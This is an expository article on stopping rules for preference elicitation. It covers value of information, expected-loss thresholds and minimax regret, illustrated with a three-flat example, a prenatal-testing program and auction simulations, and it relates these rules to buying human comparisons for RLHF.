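# When to stop asking: value-of-information stopping rules for eliciting preferences and for collecting human feedback

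## Why some questions are not worth asking

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions in order to make or recommend a decision for them. Decision analysts have long done this in interviews, and recommender systems, which suggest products or films, now do it on screen. Because people tire of answering, anyone who elicits preferences needs a rule for when to stop.

Stopping rules are possible because the best option is often clear long before the person's preferences are fully known. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give the example of a traveller who wants to escape a Wisconsin winter and is looking for warmth, good diving, a short journey and a low price. These four wishes are easy to state, and they rule out most holiday packages before anyone has to ask how many extra hours of travel better diving would be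 worth. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) states more generally that complete information about preferences takes a lot of effort to obtain and is unnecessary for most decisions.

### Utility functions and the trouble of eliciting them

A utility function represents one person's preferences by giving every outcome a numerical score. The classic way to find these scores is the standard gamble, which *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes for medical decisions. The best outcome scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For any outcome in between, the interviewer offers a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of p at which the person has no preference between the two. For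 example, the interviewer might ask a patient whether they would take a pill that cures a disabling condition with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. An option whose result is uncertain is then worth its expected utility, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

Answering is hard work. The interviewer has to repeat the question with different values of p for each outcome, and the order of those values affects the final number. People need training beforehand, and Chajewska and colleagues note that a significant share still contradict themselves. Answers are also least reliable near the point of indifference, which is the point the interviewer is trying to find. There may also be many outcomes to ask about, and the prenatal testing decision they studied had more than 70.

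Multi-attribute utility theory cuts the work down by scoring each feature of an outcome separately. In the simplest version, the additive one, the total is a weighted sum:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, uᵢ scores that level from 0 to 1, and the weights kᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. For ten attributes, this additive formula needs ten weights, while the general formula, which assumes only that each attribute has its own stable utility scale, needs 1,023 constants, one for every combination of attributes.

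The additive form holds only if the person cares about the probabilities for each attribute separately, and not about which combinations occur. A tenant might face two coin tosses. The first gives a flat that is either quiet and cheap or noisy and expensive, and the second gives one that is either quiet and expensive or noisy and cheap. Both tosses offer a one-half chance of quiet and a one-half chance of a low price, so a tenant with additive utility is indifferent between them. A tenant who dreads a flat that is both noisy and expensive prefers the second toss, and the weighted sum is the wrong formula for that tenant.

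When utility is a weighted sum of attribute scores, some comparisons need no questions, because an option that is at least as good on every attribute is at least as good overall, whatever the weights. Ha and Haddawy show that this rule can fail when utility is instead the product of two scores. A plan that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chances averages 1/2 on each attribute, but its product is always zero. A rival plan that averages only 5/12 on each has higher expected utility, because half the time it yields 1/3 on both, for a product of 1/9.

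### Three flats

Suppose an adviser has to choose one of three flats for a tenant whose utility is a weighted sum of two scores, one for quiet and one for price, with cheaper flats scoring higher on price. The adviser knows each flat's scores but not the tenant's weights, which are w for quiet and 1 − w for price.

| Flat | Quiet | Price | Utility at weight w | Average if w is uniform on 0 to 1 | Best when |
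|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w | 0.55 | w is above 0.571 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | w is between 0.375 and 0.571 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8w | 0.50 | w is below 0.375 |

The adviser's uncertainty about w is a belief, a probability distribution over the utility functions the tenant might have. This example uses the simplest belief, in which every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A real system can start from a better one. Chajewska and colleagues propose estimating the starting belief from databases of other patients' utilities, and Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019), derive theirs from a recommender's interactions with other users.

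An adviser who asks nothing should pick flat B, because it has the highest average utility under the belief, at 0.60. B is a compromise and is the tenant's best flat over only about a fifth of the range of w.

Averaging scores across possible utility functions treats a score of 0.6 under one function as the same amount of good as a score of 0.6 under another. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) concedes that this requires extra assumptions about how the scales correspond, and suggests that readers who are uneasy about this think of the scores as sums of money.

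### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed in 1966 how to calculate what information is worth. In his example, a construction company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company can estimate what the job will cost but does not know the lowest rival bid. If a spy reported that bid, the company could bid just below it when that left a profit, and lose nothing otherwise. The most it should pay the spy is the profit it expects with the report minus the profit it expects without it. Information that does not change the company's bid is worth nothing to it, even if the information is surprising.

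Chajewska and colleagues applied the idea to preferences by treating the utility function itself as the unknown quantity. Write P for the current belief and V(P) for the expected utility of the best option under it. After the person gives answer r to question q, Bayes' rule turns P into a new belief P_r: each candidate utility function gains or loses probability according to how likely it made that answer. The value of information of the question is then

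VOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) · V(P_r) − V(P)

with the sum running over the possible answers. The first term is the expected utility of choosing after the answer, the second that of choosing now. The difference is never negative, because the adviser can always ignore what the person said. The formula also values each question as if it were the last one, which makes a rule built on it a one-step (or myopic) rule.

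There is a ceiling on what any amount of questioning can achieve, namely the value of learning the whole utility function at once. This is the value of perfect information:

VPI = E[max u(x)] − max E[u(x)]

Both maxima are taken over the options, and both averages over the belief about the utility function. In the first term, the adviser picks the best option after learning the utility function. In the second, the adviser has to pick one option for all the possible utility functions.

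For the three flats, no interview about w, however long, can be worth more than 0.1205. Knowing w would help only where B is not the best flat. Flat C beats B by 0.30 at w = 0, and its lead shrinks steadily to zero at w = 0.375. Flat A beats B by 0.30 at w = 1, and its lead shrinks steadily to zero as w falls to 0.571. Plotted against w, these leads form two triangles with areas of 0.0563 and 0.0643, and the limit is their sum.

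Now let the adviser ask a single question: is w above 0.5? The tenant need not know what a weight is. It is enough to ask whether they would rather have a perfectly quiet flat at the worst price or the cheapest possible flat in the noisiest street. If the answer is yes, the average weight rises to 0.75 and flat A becomes the choice, at 0.725. If it is no, the average falls to 0.25 and C becomes the choice, at 0.70. The two answers are equally likely, so the adviser can expect 0.7125, and the question is worth 0.1125. That is 93 percent of the ceiling. (Moving the threshold to about 0.47 would be slightly better, at 0.1133.)

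Suppose the tenant says yes. The natural next step is to halve the range again by asking whether w is above 0.75. If it is, the average weight is 0.875 and A scores 0.8125. If not, the average weight is 0.625 and A scores 0.6375, still ahead of B's 0.60. The adviser recommends A either way. The average of the two scores is 0.725, the same as A's score before the question, so the question has zero value.

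Yet the adviser would learn as much about the tenant from the second answer as from the first. Each question halves the range of w, an information gain of one bit, but the first is worth 0.1125 and the second is worth nothing. Vendrov and colleagues object to choosing questions by information gain, though it is often easier to compute, because often only a small part of the information is relevant to the decision.

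A better second question would be whether w is above 0.571, the value above which A is better than B. The tenant has a one in seven chance of answering no, in which case the adviser would switch to B and gain 0.025 on average. The question is therefore worth 0.0036. Boutilier gives every question a cost, which covers the time and mental effort it takes, and counts a question as worthwhile only if its value exceeds that cost. The cost has to be in the same units as utility. If the tenant would accept a flat that was worse by 0.01 to avoid another question, the cost exceeds the question's value, and the adviser should stop and recommend A.

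Boutilier gives two reasons to stop asking. Some facts about a person's utilities have no bearing on the decision, for instance because they concern outcomes that cannot occur. Others affect it so slightly that learning them isn't worth the effort. If the question about 0.75 would be the last one, it is useless, and the adviser can establish this without knowing how much the tenant dislikes being questioned. Dropping the question about 0.571 requires an estimate of that dislike, which will be rough. Many systems therefore use a fixed threshold. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), for example, suggests ending the questions when their value drops below some tolerance or no longer outweighs the burden of the interaction.

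### Learning a reward from comparisons

People also answer questions like these to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that produces behaviour, such as a robot's movements in a given position or a language model's reply to a given prompt. For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of teaching a robot to scramble an egg. It is hard to write a formula for the reward in terms of the robot's sensors, but people can recognize a well-scrambled egg.

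Their solution was to learn the reward from people's choices. A simulated robot or game player acted under its current policy, and the program cut the footage into clips one or two seconds long. A person watched two clips and said which was better. The program used these answers to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how a person would score a piece of behaviour. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplied new clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison and made several hundred to several thousand per task, which took between half an hour and five hours.

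To get from choices to scores, one needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the person's true preferences. The tenant above always named the option with the higher utility. Reward learning usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which allows for mistakes:

Pr(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards of the two items. If the rewards are equal, each item has an even chance of being chosen. An item whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 percent chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the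 model assigned to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen item's reward was higher by 1, and 1.31 if it was lower by 1.

Developers of language models use the same method under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's comparisons of its replies and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. For the last step Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective:

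maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average predicted reward of the replies y that policy π gives to prompts x. The second is a penalty of strength τ on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, π_ref. The penalty is included because the reward model is only an estimate, and optimising the policy too strongly against it can make the policy worse in people's own judgment. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

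Lambert puts the price of a single human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, against less than a cent for a judgement by an AI model. A smaller contract with a data vendor runs to about $500,000, which buys 500,000 comparisons at $1 each or 50,000 at $10. Lambert also thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. Some projects fix the number of comparisons before training starts. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this offline form from an online form, in which developers can collect more comparisons as they go. In the online form, somebody has to decide when to stop.

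On paper, the reasoning about the flats also applies to that decision. The reward function takes the place of the tenant's utility function, a comparison is a question, and the policy is what the developer finally chooses. By that analogy, a developer should stop buying comparisons when no further answer would lead to a noticeably better policy. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that comparisons would ideally be selected by their expected value of information, but they left this to future work. Instead, they trained several reward models and asked about the clips where the models' predictions differed most, which made the results worse on some tasks. The selection rules that Liu and colleagues list as common in 2026 are still measures of uncertainty, such as the variance of a predicted reward difference or the expected information gain. By measures like these, the question about 0.75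 looks as good as the question about 0.5.

The analogy is weakest in how the options arise. The adviser had three flats and knew their scores before asking the first question. A developer has no list of finished policies to choose from, because optimisation produces the policy by searching for behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward, including behaviour that no one has yet compared with anything.

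## Stopping when the expected loss is small

An adviser who knows every option in advance, as with the three flats, can work out how much the tenant stands to lose if the questions end now. If the tenant's utility function is u, the loss is the utility of the best option under u minus the utility of the recommended option, x*. The expected loss is the average of these losses under the adviser's current belief:

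EL = E[max u(x) − u(x*)]

Chajewska and colleagues' program stops asking questions once this expected loss falls below a threshold that the analyst sets in advance. It then recommends the option with the highest average utility.

For that option, the expected loss equals the value of perfect information. The threshold therefore limits the combined value of all the questions the adviser could still ask, not just the value of the next one.

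Before the first question about the flats, the adviser recommends B and the expected loss is 0.1205. Suppose the threshold is 0.01. The adviser asks whether w, the weight on quiet, is above 0.5. If the tenant says yes, the adviser switches to flat A, which is the wrong choice only if w is between 0.5 and 0.571. The expected loss is now 0.0036, which is also the value of asking whether w is above 0.571. This is below the threshold, so the adviser stops.

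If the tenant says no, the adviser switches to flat C, which is the wrong choice if w is between 0.375 and 0.5. That is a quarter of the remaining range, and B is better there by 0.05 on average, so the expected loss is 0.0125. This is above the threshold, so the adviser has to ask again. The obvious question is whether w is above 0.375. If it is, B is the best flat, and if not, C is, so either answer reduces the expected loss to zero.

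### The program for prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues wrote their program for pregnant women deciding whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. The program covers two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, both of which raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling is more accurate and can be done earlier in the pregnancy, but it is riskier. The woman then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. A strategy is a complete plan for both decisions.

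Clinicians have often avoided interviewing patients by using one utility function for all of them, which led to the uniform advice that every woman over 35 should have a test. But preferences vary too much for one function to fit everyone. *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, a survey of 186 pregnant women, reports an average utility of 0.76 ± 0.31 for a miscarriage, on a scale that ends at 1. Interviewing every woman in full is hardly practical, though, because the model has 108 possible outcomes and women assess about ten an hour.

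The program shortens the interview by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with a belief about the woman's utilities, estimated from the records of other women.
2. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under that belief.
3. Estimate the expected loss of that strategy. If it is below the threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information, update the belief and return to step 2.

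The second step is no harder than ordinary decision analysis, because the program can average a strategy's expected utility over the belief by replacing each outcome's unknown utility with its mean.

The third step is harder to do exactly, because it depends on which strategy is best for each utility function the woman might have, so the program estimates the expected loss by sampling. It repeatedly draws a utility function at random from the belief, finds the best strategy for it, and calculates how much worse the recommended strategy would be. It then averages these losses. For the flats, three draws of w might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, for which flat B is worse than the best flat by 0.14, 0 and 0.23. The average is 0.123, and the true expected loss is 0.1205.

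Three draws will rarely come that close. Chajewska and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray, to find out how many are enough. If no single loss can exceed L, the estimate is within ε of the true expected loss with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of draws n satisfies

n ≥ L² / (4ε²δ)

Flat B is never worse than the best flat by more than 0.3, so 4,500 draws give at least a 95 percent chance of estimating its expected loss to within 0.01. This bound is cautious, and fewer draws would usually be enough. Draws take computing time but no effort from the tenant.

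### Where the starting belief comes from

Chajewska and Koller show in *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013, first presented in 2000) how to estimate a starting belief from earlier patients' records. They assume that the population consists of a few groups with similar preferences, and that utilities within each group follow a normal distribution. The records can have gaps and need not show who belongs to which group. The algorithm fills in the missing information using its current estimate of the groups, re-estimates the groups from the completed records, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

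Chajewska and Koller's data came from 51 women at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Each woman had rated 22 outcomes both by standard gambles and on a visual analogue scale, where people mark on a line how good an outcome would be. The two methods give very different numbers, so they analysed each set of ratings separately. A model with three groups fitted best in both cases, although they caution that the sample is too small to reveal the true structure of women's preferences.

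To test the stopping rule, Chajewska and colleagues used a cruder belief, with a single bell curve for each outcome and no links between outcomes. A woman's answer about one outcome involving a miscarriage therefore did not change the program's estimates of how she felt about the others. Links would probably have reduced the number of questions, but 51 records were too few to estimate them reliably.

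Recommender systems can get a starting belief more easily, because their users rate items anyway. In *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin pool the ratings of many users and then ask a new user to rate the items whose ratings have the highest value of information.

### Choosing the next question

The program asks standard gamble questions, each with a single value of the probability p. After the woman answers yes or no, the program usually moves on to a different outcome instead of varying p until she is indifferent. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility must be above p. Chajewska and colleagues call p the split point because the answer splits the range of possible utilities in two.

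The question about the flats can take the same form. A perfectly quiet flat at the worst price has utility w. The adviser can ask the tenant to choose between that flat for certain and a gamble that gives a flat perfect on both counts with probability p and one that is worst on both counts otherwise. The gamble has utility p, so a tenant who prefers the certain flat has a weight w above p.

Although p can take infinitely many values, the program has to check only those at which two strategies tie. In the flats example, with a split point of 0.5, the adviser recommends A after a yes and C after a no. But A and C tie at w = 0.467, and above that A is better, so a tenant whose weight is 0.48 will say no and get C when A would suit them better. Moving the split point down to 0.467 corrects the recommendation for all such tenants and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the question is worth slightly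 more there. The same improvement is possible at any split point where the two recommendations don't tie, so the best split point must be one where they do.

A tie can be the best split point only if the adviser would recommend one of the tied options after a yes and the other after a no. B and C tie at 0.375, but a tenant who says yes to that question has an average weight of 0.69, so the adviser would recommend A rather than B. A and B tie at 0.571, but after a no the adviser would recommend C. For the first question about the flats, this leaves 0.467 as the only candidate.

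This condition saves a lot of work in larger problems. Suppose m strategies are each best for some value of the utility in question. As the split point moves up, the average utility rises on both sides of it, so a strategy that stops being the recommendation on one side can never become the recommendation there again. The program therefore has to check at most 2m − 1 split points for each outcome. With 50 strategies, that is at most 99 split points, even though 1,225 pairs of strategies could tie.

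The number m is manageable. A decision problem can be drawn as a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event, and the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree. But Chajewska and colleagues prove that the number of strategies that are best for some value of a single outcome's utility cannot exceed the number of points in the tree. Each strategy's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that utility, and the best attainable value follows the upper edge of these lines. To compute this edge, one works back through the tree, taking the higher of the branches at each choice and averaging them at each chance event. Neither step produces more line segments than the branches had in total.

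The proof relies on those lines being straight, which they are if the utilities of different outcomes are independent or follow a joint bell curve. When the utilities are linked, an answer cuts off part of the curve and the lines bend. The program then picks its next question as if the belief were still a bell curve, which may lead to a worse question. But it calculates the expected loss from the accurate belief, so the approximation doesn't distort the decision to stop.

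Boutilier and colleagues and Vendrov and colleagues both describe finding the most valuable question as computationally prohibitive for a recommender with a large catalogue. Boutilier and colleagues do part of the calculation in advance and use bounds on the value of information to discard weak questions. Vendrov and colleagues turn the problem into a continuous one, which standard machine learning software can solve approximately.

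### Results on 51 women's records

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the records of the same 51 women, divided into five parts. They estimated the starting belief from four parts and tested the program on the fifth. The risk of an abnormality rises with the mother's age, so they ran the test separately for each possible age, using the same utility functions every time.

*Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) uses a utility scale on which 1 is a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy and 0 is the woman's own death. Analysts often put death at the bottom of the scale because they presume it is equally bad for everyone. Under the standard gamble, a loss of 0.02 on this scale is as bad for a woman as exchanging the certainty of the best outcome for a 98 percent chance of it and a 2 percent risk of death.

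The table gives the results for two thresholds, with ranges where the averages differed by age.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Fewest questions | 2 | 3 |
| Most questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Even with the stricter threshold, the program asked fewer than ten questions on average, in a model with 108 outcomes. One reason is that few strategies were likely to be best. In the 1998 analysis, which used a simpler model and 55 complete records from the same study, only four of the 18 strategies were best for any of the women. A program that only has to choose among four strategies can leave most of a woman's utilities unknown.

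In the worst case, however, the looser threshold would have given at least one woman advice that was worse for her by 0.28, which on this scale is as bad as a 28 percent risk of death. The rule allows this because it limits the average loss over all the utility functions a woman might have. If the program assigns a low probability to her actual utilities, her loss can be many times the threshold. The stricter threshold reduced the largest loss to 0.087 but required about twice as many questions.

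The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss. Chajewska and colleagues call their algorithm "safe" because a program that overestimates the loss tends to ask too many questions. They attribute the high early predictions to the broad starting belief. The algorithm's safety therefore depends on that starting belief, and a narrower one could have led the program to underestimate the loss and ask too few questions.

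The questions were also fairly easy, because they were usually well away from the point of indifference. The average distance from it was 0.41 for the first question, 0.21 for the second, 0.13 for the third, and 0.21 over 20 questions. The program had no instruction to avoid difficult questions, so this was a by-product of choosing questions by their value for the decision.

The program simulated these interviews by taking the women's answers from their recorded utility functions, so every answer was correct. Chajewska and colleagues expect that real patients might get better advice than these figures suggest, because a short interview avoids mistakes caused by fatigue. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

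Mistakes matter a great deal to this program, because it treats each answer as a fact. Suppose a tenant with a weight of 0.9 misunderstands the first question and says that w is below 0.5. The adviser asks whether it is above 0.375, and the tenant correctly says yes. The adviser now believes that w is between 0.375 and 0.5, recommends flat B and calculates an expected loss of zero. The real loss is 0.23. No later answer can repair this, because the belief gives the true weight a probability of zero. (A response model that allows for mistakes would keep some probability on it.)

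Some errors are systematic rather than slips. Hines and Larson point out in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* that standard gambles assume people maximise expected utility, and that psychologists have strong evidence that people systematically depart from this. Someone who is especially drawn to certainty will keep choosing the certain outcome, and the program will overestimate that outcome's utility however carefully the person answers.

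### Choosing the threshold

A threshold means little until someone translates it into terms the person cares about, because the same number can be negligible in one setting and serious in another. If the tenant would pay $500 a month more for a flat that is best on both counts than for one that is worst on both, a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to $5 a month, and few people would answer more questions for that. On the prenatal scale, 0.01 is equivalent to a 1 percent risk of death.

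The threshold also differs from the cost per question that Boutilier proposes. The adviser compares a cost with the value of the next question, but compares a threshold with what all possible questions could still gain. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and the tenant has just said that w is below 0.5. The expected loss is 0.0125, so the adviser stops. But asking whether w is above 0.375 would remove all of that loss, so the question is well worth asking if it costs the tenant only 0.005. If instead the threshold is 0.01 and a question costs 0.02, the adviser asks and leaves the tenant worse off by 0.0075 on average.

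Once the expected loss is smaller than the cost of one question, no further questions can reduce the loss by more than they cost, so the threshold should not be set below that cost if it is known. A threshold equal to the cost never ends the interview too early, but it may end it too late. For example, if the remaining loss is 0.05 and is spread over many outcomes, removing it might take 20 questions at 0.01 each. The adviser would continue, even though the questions would cost 0.20 in total. A rule that compares only the next question's expected benefit with its cost would avoid this, but it can stop too early when two questions are useful only together.

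Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder to answer than others. For example, a second question in a row about the same outcome is easier than a return to an earlier one. They suggest accounting for this difficulty when calculating each question's value. A fixed threshold is simpler to use because nobody has to measure this difficulty. It sets a standard for the quality of the advice that a clinic can apply to every patient, including those who don't mind answering questions.

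Chajewska and Koller mention another possible rule, stopping when little uncertainty remains about the utilities themselves. That would work poorly for the flats, for the same reason that information gain is a poor guide to the next question. After the first yes, w could still be anywhere in the upper half of its range, but the expected loss has already fallen by 97 percent.

### When the starting belief is wrong

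The expected loss is only as reliable as the belief used to calculate it. Suppose the adviser's earlier tenants all had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the adviser assumes that the new tenant's weight, w, is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Only flat A can beat flat B, and only if w is above 0.571, so the expected loss from recommending B is 0.0014. This is below a threshold of 0.01, so the adviser recommends B without asking anything.

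If the new tenant's weight is 0.95, flat A would have been better by 0.265. If new tenants' weights range evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is 0.1205, more than 80 times what the adviser calculated. The adviser asks no questions, so no answer can reveal the mistake. A belief that is too broad is much less harmful because the adviser asks some unnecessary questions but still gives good advice.

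Even accurate records can mislead in this way. The women in San Francisco had all attended a counselling session and had not yet decided on a test. Women who never attend such a session may feel differently about the risks. Chajewska and Koller also note that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A belief estimated mainly from one group will be wrong about the other.

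Chajewska and Koller suggest checking how probable a person's answers are under the starting belief, and asking additional questions if they are very improbable. They also suggest asking a few redundant questions and comparing the answers with the model's predictions. Both checks need answers, and an interview that ends after two questions provides few. An adviser who relies on a narrow belief should therefore ask some questions even when the calculated loss is already below the threshold.

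The most direct check, used in the prenatal experiment, is to compare predicted with actual losses for people whose utilities are already on record. This requires at least a few people from the population that the program will advise to complete a long interview. If no such records exist, an adviser can do without a starting belief and instead limit the maximum regret, the largest loss still possible given the answers so far.

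## Stopping when the largest possible loss is small

An adviser who has no trustworthy starting belief can keep track of what the answers rule out. At first, every weight w from 0 to 1 is possible. If the tenant says that w is above 0.5, the adviser keeps only the weights above 0.5, without deciding how probable each one is. The adviser then recommends the flat whose largest possible loss is smallest and stops asking once that loss is zero or small enough to accept.

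Write U for the set of utility functions that are consistent with the answers so far. The pairwise regret of option x against a rival y is the most by which y could turn out to be better:

R(x, y) = max [u(y) − u(x)], over all u in U

The maximum regret of x is the largest of its pairwise regrets, and minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option has:

MR(x) = max R(x, y), over all rivals y

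MMR = min MR(x), over all options x

Decision theorists had long applied minimax regret to uncertainty about the state of the world. Here it applies to the adviser's uncertainty about what the other person wants.

At the start, flat B has a maximum regret of 0.30, which is its loss at both w = 0 and w = 1. Flat A has a maximum regret of 0.70, because at w = 0 it scores 0.2 and C scores 0.9. Each flat's utility is linear in w, so its largest loss always occurs at one of the two ends of the remaining range, and the adviser has to check only those two weights.

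| Answer so far | Maximum regret of A | Of B | Of C | Recommendation | Minimax regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | B | 0.30 | 0.1205 |
| w is above 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | A | 0.05 | 0.0036 |
| w is below 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | C | 0.10 | 0.0125 |

The recommendations are the same as those of an adviser who averages over a uniform belief, but the figures used to decide when to stop are very different.

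### Why a guarantee takes more questions

An average of possible losses cannot exceed the largest, so the expected loss is never greater than minimax regret. If two advisers ask the same questions and use the same threshold, the one who limits the largest loss never stops before the one who limits the expected loss.

With a threshold of 0.01, for example, the adviser who used expected loss stopped once the tenant said that w was above 0.5. An adviser who uses minimax regret has to continue, because flat A could still be worse than B by 0.05. This adviser can stop after asking whether w is above 0.571, because one flat is then certain to be the best whichever answer the tenant gives.

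The gap between the two measures is wider when there are more unknowns. Suppose the choice between two houses depends on ten features, and the adviser knows only that each feature makes the second house better or worse by up to 0.1. The largest possible loss from recommending the first house is 1.0, which occurs only if every feature favours the second house by the full 0.1. If the features are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, they mostly cancel out, and the expected loss is about 0.07. To guarantee a loss that small, the adviser might have to halve the range of every feature four times, which takes 40 questions.

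### Computing minimax regret

With several unknowns, finding the largest possible loss takes a linear program, which finds the highest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must stay within linear limits. Standard software does this quickly. Wang and Boutilier (2003) use linear programs for decisions with uncertain results in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. The unknowns are the utilities of the possible outcomes, and an option's expected utility is a weighted sum of them. Each answer to a standard gamble question puts an upper or lower limit on one of these utilities. One linear program gives the largest possible loss from choosing one option over another, so comparing each of 50 options with every other takes 2,450 programs.

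That approach fails when customers can combine features freely. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, studied a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. To keep the problem manageable, they write the utility of a car as a sum of scores for small groups of attributes. They then use integer programs, in which some of the unknowns have to be whole numbers, such as 1 if the car has a given feature and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure alternates between two steps:

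1. Find the car with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rivals.
2. Search all possible cars for the rival that could beat this car by the most. If it could win by more than step 1 allowed for, add it to the list and repeat step 1. Otherwise stop.

The first step can underestimate minimax regret because the list leaves out most rivals. The second step gives the true maximum regret of one particular car, which can't be lower than minimax regret. Minimax regret therefore lies between the two figures, and the procedure ends when they are equal. For the car rental problem, it needed only 63 rivals and took 15 seconds. If a customer is waiting, the program can stop early and use the figure from the second step, which is still a valid guarantee.

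### Choosing a question when one answer may not help

The value of a question now depends on how much its answer would reduce minimax regret, and the reduction usually differs between yes and no. Suppose an adviser must recommend one of three films and knows nothing about the person's taste, so each film's utility could be anything from 0 to 1. Whichever film the adviser picks might be worth 0 while another is worth 1, so minimax regret is 1. The adviser can ask whether the first film's utility is above some value t. If the answer is yes, the adviser can recommend that film with a maximum regret of 1 − t. If the answer is no, the other two films are as uncertain as before, so minimax regret is still 1.

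Wang and Boutilier compare three one-step rules for choosing which question to ask. One values each question by its less helpful answer. Under that rule, every question about the films has zero value, so an adviser who stops when no question has positive value would stop immediately, with a regret of 1.

Another rule takes the plain average of the two reductions, which for the films is t/2. This is highest at t = 1, where the answer is certain to be no, so the adviser would learn nothing and then choose the same question again.

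The remaining rule weights each reduction by the probability of the answer that produces it. If all utilities are equally likely, a yes has probability 1 − t and the expected reduction is t(1 − t). The expected reduction is highest at t = 0.5, which is a sensible threshold to ask about.

Wang and Boutilier tested the rules on simulated bidders in three simultaneous auctions. Each bidder could make a low, medium or high bid for each item, which gave 27 possible decisions and eight possible sets of winnings. With the probability-weighted rule, average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. With the plain average, it was still 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than choosing questions at random. The rule based on the less helpful answer never led to more than five questions and left an average minimax regret of 0.8.

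The bidders' actual losses were much smaller than the guarantees. Under the probability-weighted rule, the average loss was below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20. The adviser couldn't have known this without a belief about the bidders' utilities, so about 15 of the first 20 questions served to prove that the advice was good.

The probability-weighted rule uses a belief only to choose questions, so if the belief is wrong, the adviser may ask more questions than necessary, but the limit on the loss still holds. Wang and Boutilier checked this with simulated travellers choosing among 20 flights from Toronto to San Francisco. The travellers' utilities were tightly clustered, and a program with a rough description of the cluster found the best flight for every traveller within four questions. A program that wrongly assumed a uniform distribution also reduced the regret very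 quickly.

### Catalogues with millions of options

Boutilier and colleagues ask users whether one unknown number in the utility function is above a given value, a question that can be phrased as a standard gamble. The simplest strategy is to pick the number with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits and ask about the midpoint. If there are n unknown numbers, and m is the widest possible gap between the upper and lower limits on an option's total utility, then about n · log₂(m/ε) questions are enough to reduce minimax regret to ε. With ten unknown numbers and m = 1, reaching 0.01 can take seven rounds of ten questions. In some problems, no other way of choosing these questions reduces regret faster.

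In most problems, though, many of the unknown numbers hardly matter. Under Boutilier and colleagues' best strategy, the program considers only two options, the one it would currently recommend and the rival that could beat it by the most. It asks about the number in these options' utilities that has the widest range of possible values.

They also suggest asking the person to compare the two options directly, though they did not test this. For the flats, the adviser could first ask whether the tenant prefers A or B. If the tenant chooses A, then A is certainly the best flat. If the tenant chooses B, then w is below 0.571, and C has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.157. The adviser then asks whether the tenant prefers B or C, and either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero. One or two questions are therefore enough to find the best flat for certain, and both are about flats the tenant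 could rent.

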